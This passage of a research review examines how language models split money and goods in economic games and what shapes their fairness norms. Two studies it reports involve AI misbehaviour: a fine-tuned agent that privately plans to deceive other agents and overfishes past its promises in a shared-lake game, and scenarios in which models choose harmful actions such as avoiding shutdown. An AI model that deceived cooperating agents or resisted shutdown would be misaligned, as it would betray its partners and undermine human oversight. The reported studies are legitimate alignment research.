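However, distillation also makes a model more like its teacher. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) found that training a model on Claude's outputs raised its similarity to Claude from 0.59 to 0.72 on a measure of how models use software tools. Neither study tested fairness, so the 33% offer could come from Qwen, DeepSeek or both. Giving the same prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and to Alibaba's version would help separate their influences.

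#### Size and version

The two smallest models in Araujo and Uhlig's sample were also the two most generous. Age fits the results just as well, since the three models from 2023 and 2024 all offered at least 44% and the three newer ones offered no more than 33%. With only one or two models per developer, the sample can't be used to separate the effects of size, age and developer.

Among the models Polachek and colleagues tested, newer versions often offered more. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, a larger gap than most differences between developers. Eight of the ten models come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By a rough calculation, grouping these eight by developer accounts for about 16% of the variation in their average offers, compared with an average of 29% for random groupings.

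The eight averages show no sign of a developer effect, though they are too few to rule one out. The other comparison in the table shows no sign of one either, since each of the three developers has at least one model that offers more when the other side can refuse and at least one that does not.

#### Reasoning

Reasoning has a more consistent effect on generosity. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran the dictator game 100 times with and without reasoning, using models from each of four developers.

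| Developer | Given without reasoning | Given with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49.6% (GPT-4o) | 42.0% (o1) |
| Google | 47.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 29.7% (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 48.8% (V3) | 27.6% (R1) |
| Anthropic | 41.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 32.1% (extended thinking on) |

Reasoning models gave less in every family, by 8 to 21 points, while the models without reasoning were all within 9 points of one another. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses one model with reasoning turned on or off, while the other pairs also differ in their training.

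Li and Shirado also added reasoning to GPT-4o, without changing the model, in a public goods game, where players can pay into a fund that benefits everyone. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once and in 33% when it worked through fifteen steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Instructions like that could lower contributions even if reasoning itself did not.

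Other experiments suggest that reasoning moves models toward whatever earns them the most, which means keeping the money in the dictator game but can mean cooperating in other games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models free-rode on others' contributions in public goods games much more often than ordinary models, which almost never did. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models played a game in which cooperating earns the most whatever the other player does. Reasoning models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6, almost always cooperated, while models without reasoning often failed to.

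The developer still matters in some cases. Li and Shirado found that in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players earns more by not cooperating, o1 cooperated in 16 of 100 trials and DeepSeek-R1 in none, but Claude with extended thinking cooperated in 96. Refusals also varied by developer. The smallest share a responder would accept was lower for o1 than for GPT-4o (6.8% against 10.0%), but much higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3 (21.9% against 10.0%).

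#### Wording and the choice of game

DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% as a dictator in Li and Shirado's experiment but almost always gave nothing in Polachek and colleagues' version, which recommends giving the minimum. Gemma required at least 12% on average in one study, but *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports that it accepts any positive offer. Differences this large under one model or family name make it risky to compare figures from different studies.

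Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of wording. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicts choices from the payoffs under some descriptions. They then used it to predict choices under another description, and compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to that description alone.

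The measure of mismatch, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. These are worst-case figures and do not mean that half of the offers changed. Wording mattered about ten times as much when models divided money as when they chose between gambles. Asking the models to reason first reduced the mismatch on average but increased it in the ultimatum game, perhaps because reasoning gave them more room to elaborate on the story.

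The choice of game used to test a model can matter as much as the wording. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated models' preferences from fifteen standard tests, including tests of aversion to inequality. The estimates did not consistently predict the same models' choices in three social dilemmas. Estimates from one dilemma helped predict choices in the others, so the models have some regular tendencies that the standard tests miss. A model's choices in a dictator game alone are therefore weak evidence of a general fairness norm.

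A good test of whether model family affects answers would give every model the same wording and include several sizes, versions and reasoning settings from each developer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) comes close, putting questions from cognitive psychology to a large current model, a smaller current model and a large older model from each of four families. Claude models answered much like GPT models on questions about both preferences and beliefs, Llama models did so on preferences, and Gemini models did so on beliefs. The same design could be used with fairness games.

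### How far recent models have converged

Recent commercial models are closer together than the six-model experiment suggests, but the evidence that they have moved closer over time is weak. Gu's range of 30% to 47% is narrow partly because two of the five assistants are Google's and Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. Gu also tested large commercial products instead of the small downloadable models tested earlier, so the difference from the earlier results need not reflect a change over time. Commercial models without reasoning already gave 41% to 50% in Li and Shirado's dictator game in early 2025.

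Some recent models are also exceptions. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5%, though it is newer than most of the generous models. Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released within two months of it, offered 37% under the same instructions.

The most recent study, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), tested how models share a burden. It used one model from each of five developers, all of a kind that a company might deploy in large numbers: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. Six copies of the same model each received 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below 120 units, every copy lost its remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

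Four of the five models contributed close to an equal share of 20 units whenever there was any risk. Contributing makes sense for the group only when the risk is above one half, because below that the group keeps more on average if nobody contributes. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit. Replacing terms such as "disaster" with neutral wording did not change this.

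The models seem to agree by default more than by calculation. In separate questions, several correctly identified which course would pay more at each level of risk, yet they kept contributing about the same amount. An equal division is also easy to find in this game, since 120 units from six players over ten rounds is exactly 2 each per round. When the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

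Equal division is much less common in open negotiation. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 15.9% of rounds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 10.7% for GPT-5 mini. Across all the models, about half of the equal splits coincided with a worse joint outcome than the agents could have reached, because their projects needed different things. GPT-5 mini differs much less from the other models here than it does in its ultimatum offers.

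Current models also respond to some instructions in the same way. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), raising an altruism setting from 1 to 5 made GPT-4.1, two GPT-5.6 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 give more in the dictator game. The comparison uses correlations between the setting and the amount given, which can be the same for two models even if one gives far more at every setting.

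## Which principle of division models apply

Half of $100 is easy to recognise as an equal share because a dollar is worth the same to both players. It is harder to divide a painting between two heirs, who may value it differently and can't cut it in half. In such cases several principles of fairness compete, so two models can both aim at a fair division and recommend different ones.

### The principles and an example

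Researchers who study fair division usually assume that people can give each good a numerical value, and that a share is worth the sum of its goods' values. In the table, n is the number of people, A_i is person i's share, and v_i(A_i) is what that share is worth to person i.

| Principle | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Each share is worth the same to the person who gets it | v_i(A_i) = v_j(A_j) |
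| Proportionality | Everyone gets at least 1/n of what all the goods are worth to them | v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(all goods)/n |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody values another person's share above their own | v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) |
| Envy-freeness up to one good | Taking some single good out of the other share would end any envy | v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j without g), for some good g |
| Maximin share | Everyone gets at least what they could secure by sorting the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one | v_i(A_i) ≥ the highest possible value of i's worst bundle |
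| Priority to the worst off | The smallest share is worth as much as possible | maximise the lowest v_i(A_i) |
| Total welfare | The shares together are worth as much as possible | maximise the sum of v_i(A_i) |
| Merit | People who worked or contributed more get more | depends on facts about the past |
| Need | People who lack more get more | depends on facts about each person's situation |

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) constructed a problem in which these principles conflict. Two people, Ana and Ben, divide three goods, which can be pictured as a painting, a clock and a rug. The painting is worth 45 to Ana and 35 to Ben, the clock is worth 20 to Ana and 40 to Ben, and the rug is worth 35 to Ana and 25 to Ben.

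| Principle | Ana gets | Ben gets | Worth to Ana and Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | rug | painting | 35 and 35 | 70 |
| Envy-freeness | painting | clock | 45 and 40 | 85 |
| Priority to the worst off | painting | clock, rug | 45 and 65 | 110 |
| Total welfare | painting, rug | clock | 80 and 40 | 120 |

Equality and envy-freeness are possible here only if one good goes to nobody. Even the equal division leaves Ana envious, because she values Ben's painting at 45 and her own rug at only 35. Proportionality is impossible because each person would need goods they value at 50 or more. With only three goods, one person must get at most one, and neither person values any single good that highly.

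The weaker criteria can be met, but they don't single out one division. Ana's maximin share is 45, because her most even split is the painting against the rest. Ben's is 40, with the clock against the rest. The last two divisions in the table both meet these thresholds and are envy-free up to one good. For example, when Ana has the painting and the rug, Ben values her share at 60 and his own at 40, but he would value hers at only 25 without the painting.

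Ana and Ben could divide the goods by merit only if they knew who had earned or paid for them, and by need only if they knew who was worse off beforehand. The numbers include neither fact, and most tests of language models leave both out.

### Dividing goods between other people

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models ten small problems from a 2007 questionnaire in which people had named the division they found fairest. In most of the problems, the model was a planner, who divides goods between other people and keeps nothing. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The table gives the percentage of answers that satisfied each principle, and one answer can satisfy several.

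| | Equality (smallest possible gap) | Envy-freeness | Priority to the worst off | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

People and models differ most in how often they choose equal shares. In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. One way of handing out the goods gives them shares worth 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the person with 40 makes all three shares equal. Of the people who answered, 55% proposed this division, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's.

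The models may have failed to find the equal division. Often only one division makes the gap smallest, so a planner has to search for it. The models' explanations describe a shortcut: handing out goods one at a time to people who value them highly. This tends to raise the total or avoid envy but rarely produces equality.

To separate the two possibilities, Hosseini and Khanna had the models choose from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini chose it less than 2% of the time and Llama less than 1%. The four models had looked almost identical on equality when they made up their own divisions.

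When the prompt asked for the "most desirable" division or just "an allocation", instead of the "fairest" division, all four models mostly maximised total welfare. Some answers also depended on details irrelevant to every principle. In one problem with a fixed answer format, Gemini chose one division 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after the researchers listed the goods in a different order.

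#### Claude, Gemini and GPT on larger problems

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) of the University of Toronto tested three of the same models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a much larger set of problems. They generated the problems at random, typically with five people and fifteen goods. They told the models to divide the goods fairly, give every good to someone, and answer without any reasoning.

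They scored envy-freeness up to one good from 0 to 1. A score of 0.35 means that someone values their own share at 35% of what they think another person's share is worth after its best good is removed. For comparison, they used an algorithm that maximises the product of the values people place on their own shares. This algorithm always satisfies the criterion.

| | Envy-freeness up to one good | Total welfare, as a share of the maximum |
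|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 94% |
| Algorithm | 1.00 | 86% |

The models achieved 6 to 8 percentage points more of the maximum possible welfare than the algorithm, but left people far more envious. The problems were designed to create a sharp conflict between total welfare and envy-freeness. One person's values could add up to more than twice another's, and maximising the total then favours whoever has the larger values. The models came closer to envy-freeness on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods.

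Describing the goods as heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference, but changing the goal made more. When Cookson and colleagues presented envy-freeness up to one good as a purely mathematical task, without mentioning fairness, GPT-4o and Gemini followed it even in problems where it reduced total welfare. Claude still favoured higher total welfare. The researchers suggest that the word "fair" leads models to mix the stated criterion with their own notions of fairness.

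The ranking of the three models is less stable than their shared preference for total welfare. *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the study, drew each value independently, which made fairness and welfare easier to combine. Claude was clearly ahead of both other models in that version, but it is level with GPT-4o on envy-freeness in the later one.

#### Equality against output in newer models

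Two tests of newer planners had opposite results. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had twenty models assign tasks one at a time to twelve smaller language models of unequal ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like being offered work. On a scale where 1 means all twelve get the same number of tasks, the twenty models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82.

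Shi and colleagues call this a utilitarian orientation, but the models did not maximize utility very well. The most efficient one scored 69 points for correct answers relative to cost, while a simple rule of choosing the recipients with the best record scored 122. The models also saw only the three most recent turns, which made it hard to keep track of who had received what.

Results on this test do vary somewhat by developer. All three DeepSeek models spread tasks more evenly than any of the eight models from OpenAI and Google. Two of Anthropic's three models scored in the same range as DeepSeek's, and the third scored about the same as GPT-4o, the most even of the OpenAI and Google models.

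*EconEvals* (2025) had sixteen models assign larger and smaller tasks to four workers over thirty rounds. Larger tasks paid more, and giving them to the most productive workers earned the company more. The prompt named two conflicting goals, maximising revenue and minimising differences in pay, and did not say how to weigh them. Full equality would have reduced revenue by about 30%. On a scale from 0 for equality to 1 for revenue, fifteen of the models scored 0.33 or lower.

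The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.03, so Google's models covered almost the whole range, while Anthropic's ran from 0.01 to 0.19 and OpenAI's from 0.00 to 0.23. A model's average also doesn't necessarily reflect a consistent balance. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.19, but each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the models that divided most equally in *EconEvals*, but it was the third least equal in Shi and colleagues' test. The most likely reasons are that *EconEvals* named equal pay as a goal and let models look up earlier rounds. How much a model favors equality therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the task makes inequality explicit and easy to track.

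### Judging one's own share

A claimant receives one of the shares and decides whether it is good enough. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared models with 150 people in this role. They paired each person with one run of each model and gave both the same ten questions in the same order, which produced 1,500 answers per model.

In each question, four pirates divide ten items. In one, a pirate gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to them, out of treasure worth $236. This satisfies proportionality because a quarter of the treasure is $59. The questions cover seven types of allocation. Five meet formal criteria: envy-freeness, envy-freeness up to one good, proportionality, proportionality up to one good (adding a single item would bring the share up to a quarter), and the maximin share. The other two are a share just below the maximin share and a share worth at least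 half of the treasure.

Some participants said whether they found their share acceptable. Others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate, and Han and colleagues took keeping it to mean that the participant judged it fair.

| | Agreement with people's answers | Judged the share acceptable | Kept the share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B (Microsoft) | 67% | 63% | 26% |
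| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 25% | 46% |

Agreement of 55% to 67% is low, since guessing on a yes-or-no question would match people half the time. But people disagree with one another, so no model could have reached 100%. Models matched people best on very small and very large shares, where people mostly agreed.

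Models and people ranked the criteria in the same order, but the models were stricter. People accepted shares that met only a relaxed criterion about half the time. Most models accepted them much less often, and the strongest reasoning models almost never did. These reasoning models also judged envy-free allocations fair more often than people did, so they distinguished much more sharply between exact and approximate guarantees. When goods are indivisible, an exact guarantee is often impossible, as it was for Ana and Ben, and a claimant this strict would refuse divisions that most people would accept.

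More capable models did not agree with people more often. Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters, did so more often than GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the test. Models from the same developer also differed. DeepSeek-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained by distillation, called its share acceptable more than twice as often as DeepSeek-R1.

When participants could see what the shares were worth to the other pirates, Han and colleagues could tell whom a swap would help. All the models accepted more than 80% of the swaps that benefited both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. Most models never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while a substantial fraction of people accepted such swaps. The researchers connect these swaps with concern for others, but some people may have accepted them because they misread the numbers.

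The refusal to give anything up contrasts with the ultimatum game, where some models offer more than half. The two results come mostly from different models, so the contrast may not hold within any single model. The tasks also differ, because a pirate who keeps a good share does not risk having it rejected.

### Luck, effort and need

Economists study merit with experiments in which two workers earn unequal amounts and an uninvolved spectator may move money from one to the other. The experimenter varies whether the difference came from performance or chance. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), which studies MBA students, sorts spectators into three types. Egalitarians equalise the earnings whatever their source, and libertarians leave them unchanged. Meritocrats move more money the larger the role of chance, and equalise completely when chance decided everything. *Inequality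 of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) presents a theoretical model of spectators who care about merit but can't see how well each worker performed. In the model, they move more money the more likely it is that chance decided the outcome.

No one seems to have published this experiment with language models, so we don't know which type each family resembles. *EconEvals* comes close because its workers differ in productivity, but it cannot separate rewarding merit from pursuing efficiency. Giving the largest and best-paid tasks to the most productive workers rewards their contribution and also raises revenue, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview's high score could reflect either motive. A spectator experiment avoids this problem because moving money after the work is done leaves the total unchanged.

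There is slightly more evidence on need. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models had to choose which of two academics' requests to grant. The larger models favoured people from the Global South over people from the Global North, and PhD candidates over tenured professors, citing need in similar terms for both choices. Two small open-weight models more often chose the person from the Global North, Gemma 85% of the time and Llama 70%. In a pilot study, models that considered one request at a time approved them all, so the preference appeared only when helping one person meant turning down another.

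The larger models' choices fit their stated reasons. They chose people from the Global South less often when both academics were postdocs or professors than when both were PhD candidates, as expected if seniority makes someone seem less in need. But region and rank are only rough signs of need, so an experiment that stated each person's income or resources would be a better test.

### Why the role changes the answer

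The same model may apply different principles as claimant, planner and judge because the tasks differ. A planner has to construct a division, and the most equal one can be hard to find, while a judge only has to recognise a fair division among those offered. This could explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely produced equal divisions but usually chose them from a list of options.

When a model is one of the claimants, how it compares its share depends on the question it is asked. Han and colleagues used another model to label the main criterion in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When the models were shown only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, 75% to 100% of the reasoning relied on proportionality. When they could swap shares, 65% to 97% of the reasoning concerned only their own gain, except where the allocation was envy-free. Written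 reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but the answers changed too. Most of the models, like people, would often trade away a share they judged acceptable.

Hosseini and Khanna tested the effect of the planner's role more directly by making the planner one of the recipients in an otherwise nearly identical problem. People's answers did not change significantly, but the models' did, and not always in their own favour. Gemini 1.5 Pro most often gave the third person goods worth 52 when it was an outsider, but most often took goods worth 97 when it was that person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave the second person goods worth 60 as an outsider, but only 40 when it was that person.

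How a model judges a person also doesn't always match how it divides money. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models rated someone who had judged an individual by group statistics, from 1 (most negative) to 7 (most positive). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings averaged 1.01 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.76, close to the human average of 2.49. Claude's low ratings carried over into how it then allocated money, but GPT-4o's did not.

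## What pretraining data contributes

A model could learn a fairness norm from several kinds of pretraining text. Some text describes ordinary sharing. After a sentence about two friends who find $20 in the street, the next words are often some version of "they split it", and a model that learns to predict those words may later make equal offers. Game theory textbooks, which derive a one-cent offer, could instead lead a model to make unequal ones. Reports of experiments record what people actually gave.

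Other text describes how people or AI systems behave without ever mentioning dividing money. A model trained on many accounts of fraud may predict that others will cheat. One trained on accounts of obliging AI assistants may give more away when it plays an assistant.

These influences should appear in different situations. Textbook reasoning should have the most effect when a prompt reads like a textbook. Expectations about other people should matter when the other player can refuse an offer or repay a gift, but much less in the dictator game, where the other player can do neither.

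Most developers, including those of GPT, Claude and Gemini, don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't check whether the more generous model families learned from more accounts of sharing. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for its OLMo models, is a rare exception. Researchers therefore rely on less direct evidence, which they get by training a model on text they produced themselves, comparing base models, changing the language of the prompt, or altering a well-known game.

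### Four descriptions of the people who use AI

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI users change how a model treats people. They drew 1,625 everyday uses of chatbots, such as a researcher surveying a field, from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. A Gemma model then wrote news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents in sets of four. The documents in each set had the same task, setting and genre, and differed only in the main motive they attributed to users.

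Users in the prosocial version want to help others, and those in the antisocial version want to exploit others. In the remaining versions, users pursue their own legitimate goals or just want to finish a task. When the task is a literature survey, for example, prosocial researchers make findings accessible to the public, while antisocial ones leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders.

Each of the four corpora contained 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each corpus, and repeated this three times with different random seeds to see how much the results depended on chance. After fine-tuning, the antisocial models had a 98% rate of endorsing claims that users mostly exploit others, compared with 7% for the original model.

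#### Trust and giving

In the trust game, the model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. In a separate question, the researchers asked how much the model expected back if it sent all $10.

When the models had no record of the other player's behaviour, the prosocial models expected more back than the antisocial ones. They also sent more to people in general and to users of AI assistants. In one set of prompts they sent $5.50 on average, compared with $4.10 for the antisocial models and $3.50 for the original. Another set gives separate results for each kind of partner:

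| Other player | Original model expects back | Original model sends | Antisocial models expect back | Antisocial models send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $11.30 | $1.54 | $9.73 | $3.47 |
| A user of AI assistants | $10.60 | $0.42 | $7.04 | $3.01 |
| An AI agent | $14.48 | $1.04 | $8.83 | $5.29 |

A model's stated predictions are a poor guide to what it does. A player who cares only about expected money should send all $10 when they expect more than $10 back, and nothing when they expect less. The original model predicted a profit from every kind of partner but sent very little, while the antisocial models predicted a loss and sent more.

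Documents about AI users seem to have raised transfers regardless of the motive they described. Control documents about good or bad luck that was nobody's fault did not raise them. The most informative comparison is therefore between the prosocial and antisocial models, whose training differed only in the motive described.

That comparison shows distrust of people specifically. When the record showed a person returning little in ten exchanges, the antisocial models sent that person $0.08, but they sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. The prosocial models sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 when the device decided. With a record of only three such exchanges, though, both kinds of model sent a person nothing.

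The dictator game is closer to a test of fairness, because the recipient can't return any money, but its results were unstable. Gifts still tripled, so giving also increased the total. On average, the prosocial models gave more to AI users than the antisocial models, which gave $0.87 with an equally large standard error. With three seeds, this means two of the antisocial models gave almost nothing and the third gave about $2.60. The antisocial models gave a person $3.02 on average, with a standard error of $2.29, while the original model gave nothing.

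Kumar and colleagues also produced a second antisocial corpus that avoided describing how AI assistants behave. Models trained on it had an equally low opinion of users, yet in the dictator game they gave a person $9.39 of their $10. Believing that people are exploitative therefore doesn't determine how much a model gives them. The experiment is much stronger evidence that text can change a model's trust than that it can change the model's fairness norm.

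Real training data would never consist entirely of documents like these, so the researchers also mixed them into ordinary web text. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the tokens, the models endorsed the antisocial claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. That 1% was about 130 documents, which each model saw about three times. The 1% mixture changed the models' beliefs but did not clearly change their behaviour. They sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 after training on it, compared with $3.51 after training on antisocial documents alone.

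#### One agent and a shared lake

The largest effects came from a game in which five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills exactly. Groups of five original Qwen models kept fish in the lake for all twelve months.

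When an antisocial model replaced one of the five, all 15 groups exhausted the lake, after 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons in the first month, while each of the others caught 10. In every run it wrote a private plan to mislead them that month. When it promised a limit, it exceeded that limit 82% of the time. In one run it chose to catch 12 tons instead of the agreed 10 because it could explain away such a small excess, then told the others it had not meant to upset the balance.

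Kumar and colleagues repeated the work on OLMo 3.1 32B. The table gives the number of groups that lasted twelve months.

| Group | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Four originals, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Four originals, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

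The harm done by one antisocial agent appears in both families. However, five prosocial models also did worse than five original models in both families, so the fine-tuning probably did some damage regardless of its content. For example, it caused some Qwen models to answer in the wrong format, and a short extra round of training reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Such damage can't easily explain the gap between prosocial and antisocial models, which had the same amount of training.

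The trust results also differed on OLMo. Prosocial models again sent more money to an unfamiliar person than antisocial models did ($3.40 against $1.10), and this time the antisocial models sent less than the $2.30 the original model sent. But the prosocial models expected slightly less back, $12.60 against $13.20. They also sent more than the antisocial models to a random device with a bad record, whereas the Qwen models did the reverse.

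Beliefs about users probably don't explain why today's commercial families differ. In a small survey by Kumar and colleagues, five leading models all gave legitimate self-advancement as the most common motive for using AI, but their decisions in the games varied widely.

### Why fine-tuning on documents is only a stand-in

Fine-tuning on documents resembles pretraining in that the model learns by predicting text, without being rewarded for particular answers. The order differs, because the Qwen and OLMo models had already gone through post-training, so the new documents were the last thing they learned from. In an ordinary model, post-training comes after pretraining and can weaken or reverse what the model learned from the text. The scale also differs. Kumar and colleagues used about 43 million tokens on a single theme, while developers pretrain models on trillions of tokens of text that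 contradicts itself on almost every subject.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining text itself in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In some versions, about 1% of the text was additional documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown.

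The base model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered this to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. All the models then received identical post-training. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

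So pretraining text can have an effect that lasts through post-training. But after post-training, the model trained on the bad examples chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make it easier to train away later. Whatever the reason, how a text changes a base model does not reliably predict how the finished assistant will differ. Antisocial documents in real pretraining data might therefore not produce an assistant like Kumar and colleagues' antisocial models.

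When Tice and colleagues added good examples only during the last tenth of base-model training, they still got most of the benefit. This makes late fine-tuning a more reasonable substitute for pretraining, but it also suggests that fine-tuning may exaggerate the influence of text that appears early in training.

No one seems to have run the same experiment with accounts of sharing, and cost is one likely reason. Each of these pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

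### Differences among base models

If pretraining explains the differences between families, base models should already show them. Base models do differ, at least in the words they favour. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models, the models that score answers in RLHF. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model, and these ten were built on either Llama or Gemma. Each scored possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

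Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when both learned from the same preference data, and the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed it. It must therefore come from pretraining, though not necessarily from the pretraining text, since the two families also differ in design and training method.

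The Llama-based models also ranked words about fairness higher when the question was positive, but a model's word preferences don't show how it would divide money. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, Gemma 3 offered 23% and the small Llama model offered 68%, even though Gemma's preference for "love" over "success" might suggest that it is the more generous family.

Base models also register fairness internally. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) covers seven base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. In all seven, statements about each of five moral themes, including fairness, produce measurably different internal activity from statements about social convention. A model can make this distinction without following any particular norm of fairness, so games test its norms more directly.

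In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had seven base models play several games. In the public goods game, every unit a player contributes to a shared fund returns a fixed amount to each player. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone, but each volunteer pays a cost. Copies of the same model played together for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table shows how often the models contributed or volunteered under the best and worst terms tested.

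| Base model | Developer | Contributes, return of 0.8 | Contributes, return of 0.4 | Volunteers, cost 12.5% of benefit | Volunteers, cost 87.5% of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Hugging Face (US) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeek (China) | 98.6% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta (US) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral (France) | 47.9% | 47.9% | 51.4% | 49.8% |
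| InternLM2 7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | 36.9% | 37.9% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI (US) | 20.3% | 4.8% | 83.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba (China) | 16.8% | 12.8% | 98.3% | 82.3% |

Much of the very wide spread may have nothing to do with fairness. Five of the seven models each behave almost the same whether cooperating means giving up a little or a lot. Models with no training as assistants had to write a rationale and then choose an option by its label. A habit of choosing one label, or of choosing almost at random, could produce the same numbers.

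SmolLM2 appears extremely cooperative except in the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum of money. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower one, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other. Cooperating means claiming a lot, but SmolLM2's average claim is only about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A general norm of cooperation would not produce both this low claim and the cooperation seen elsewhere.

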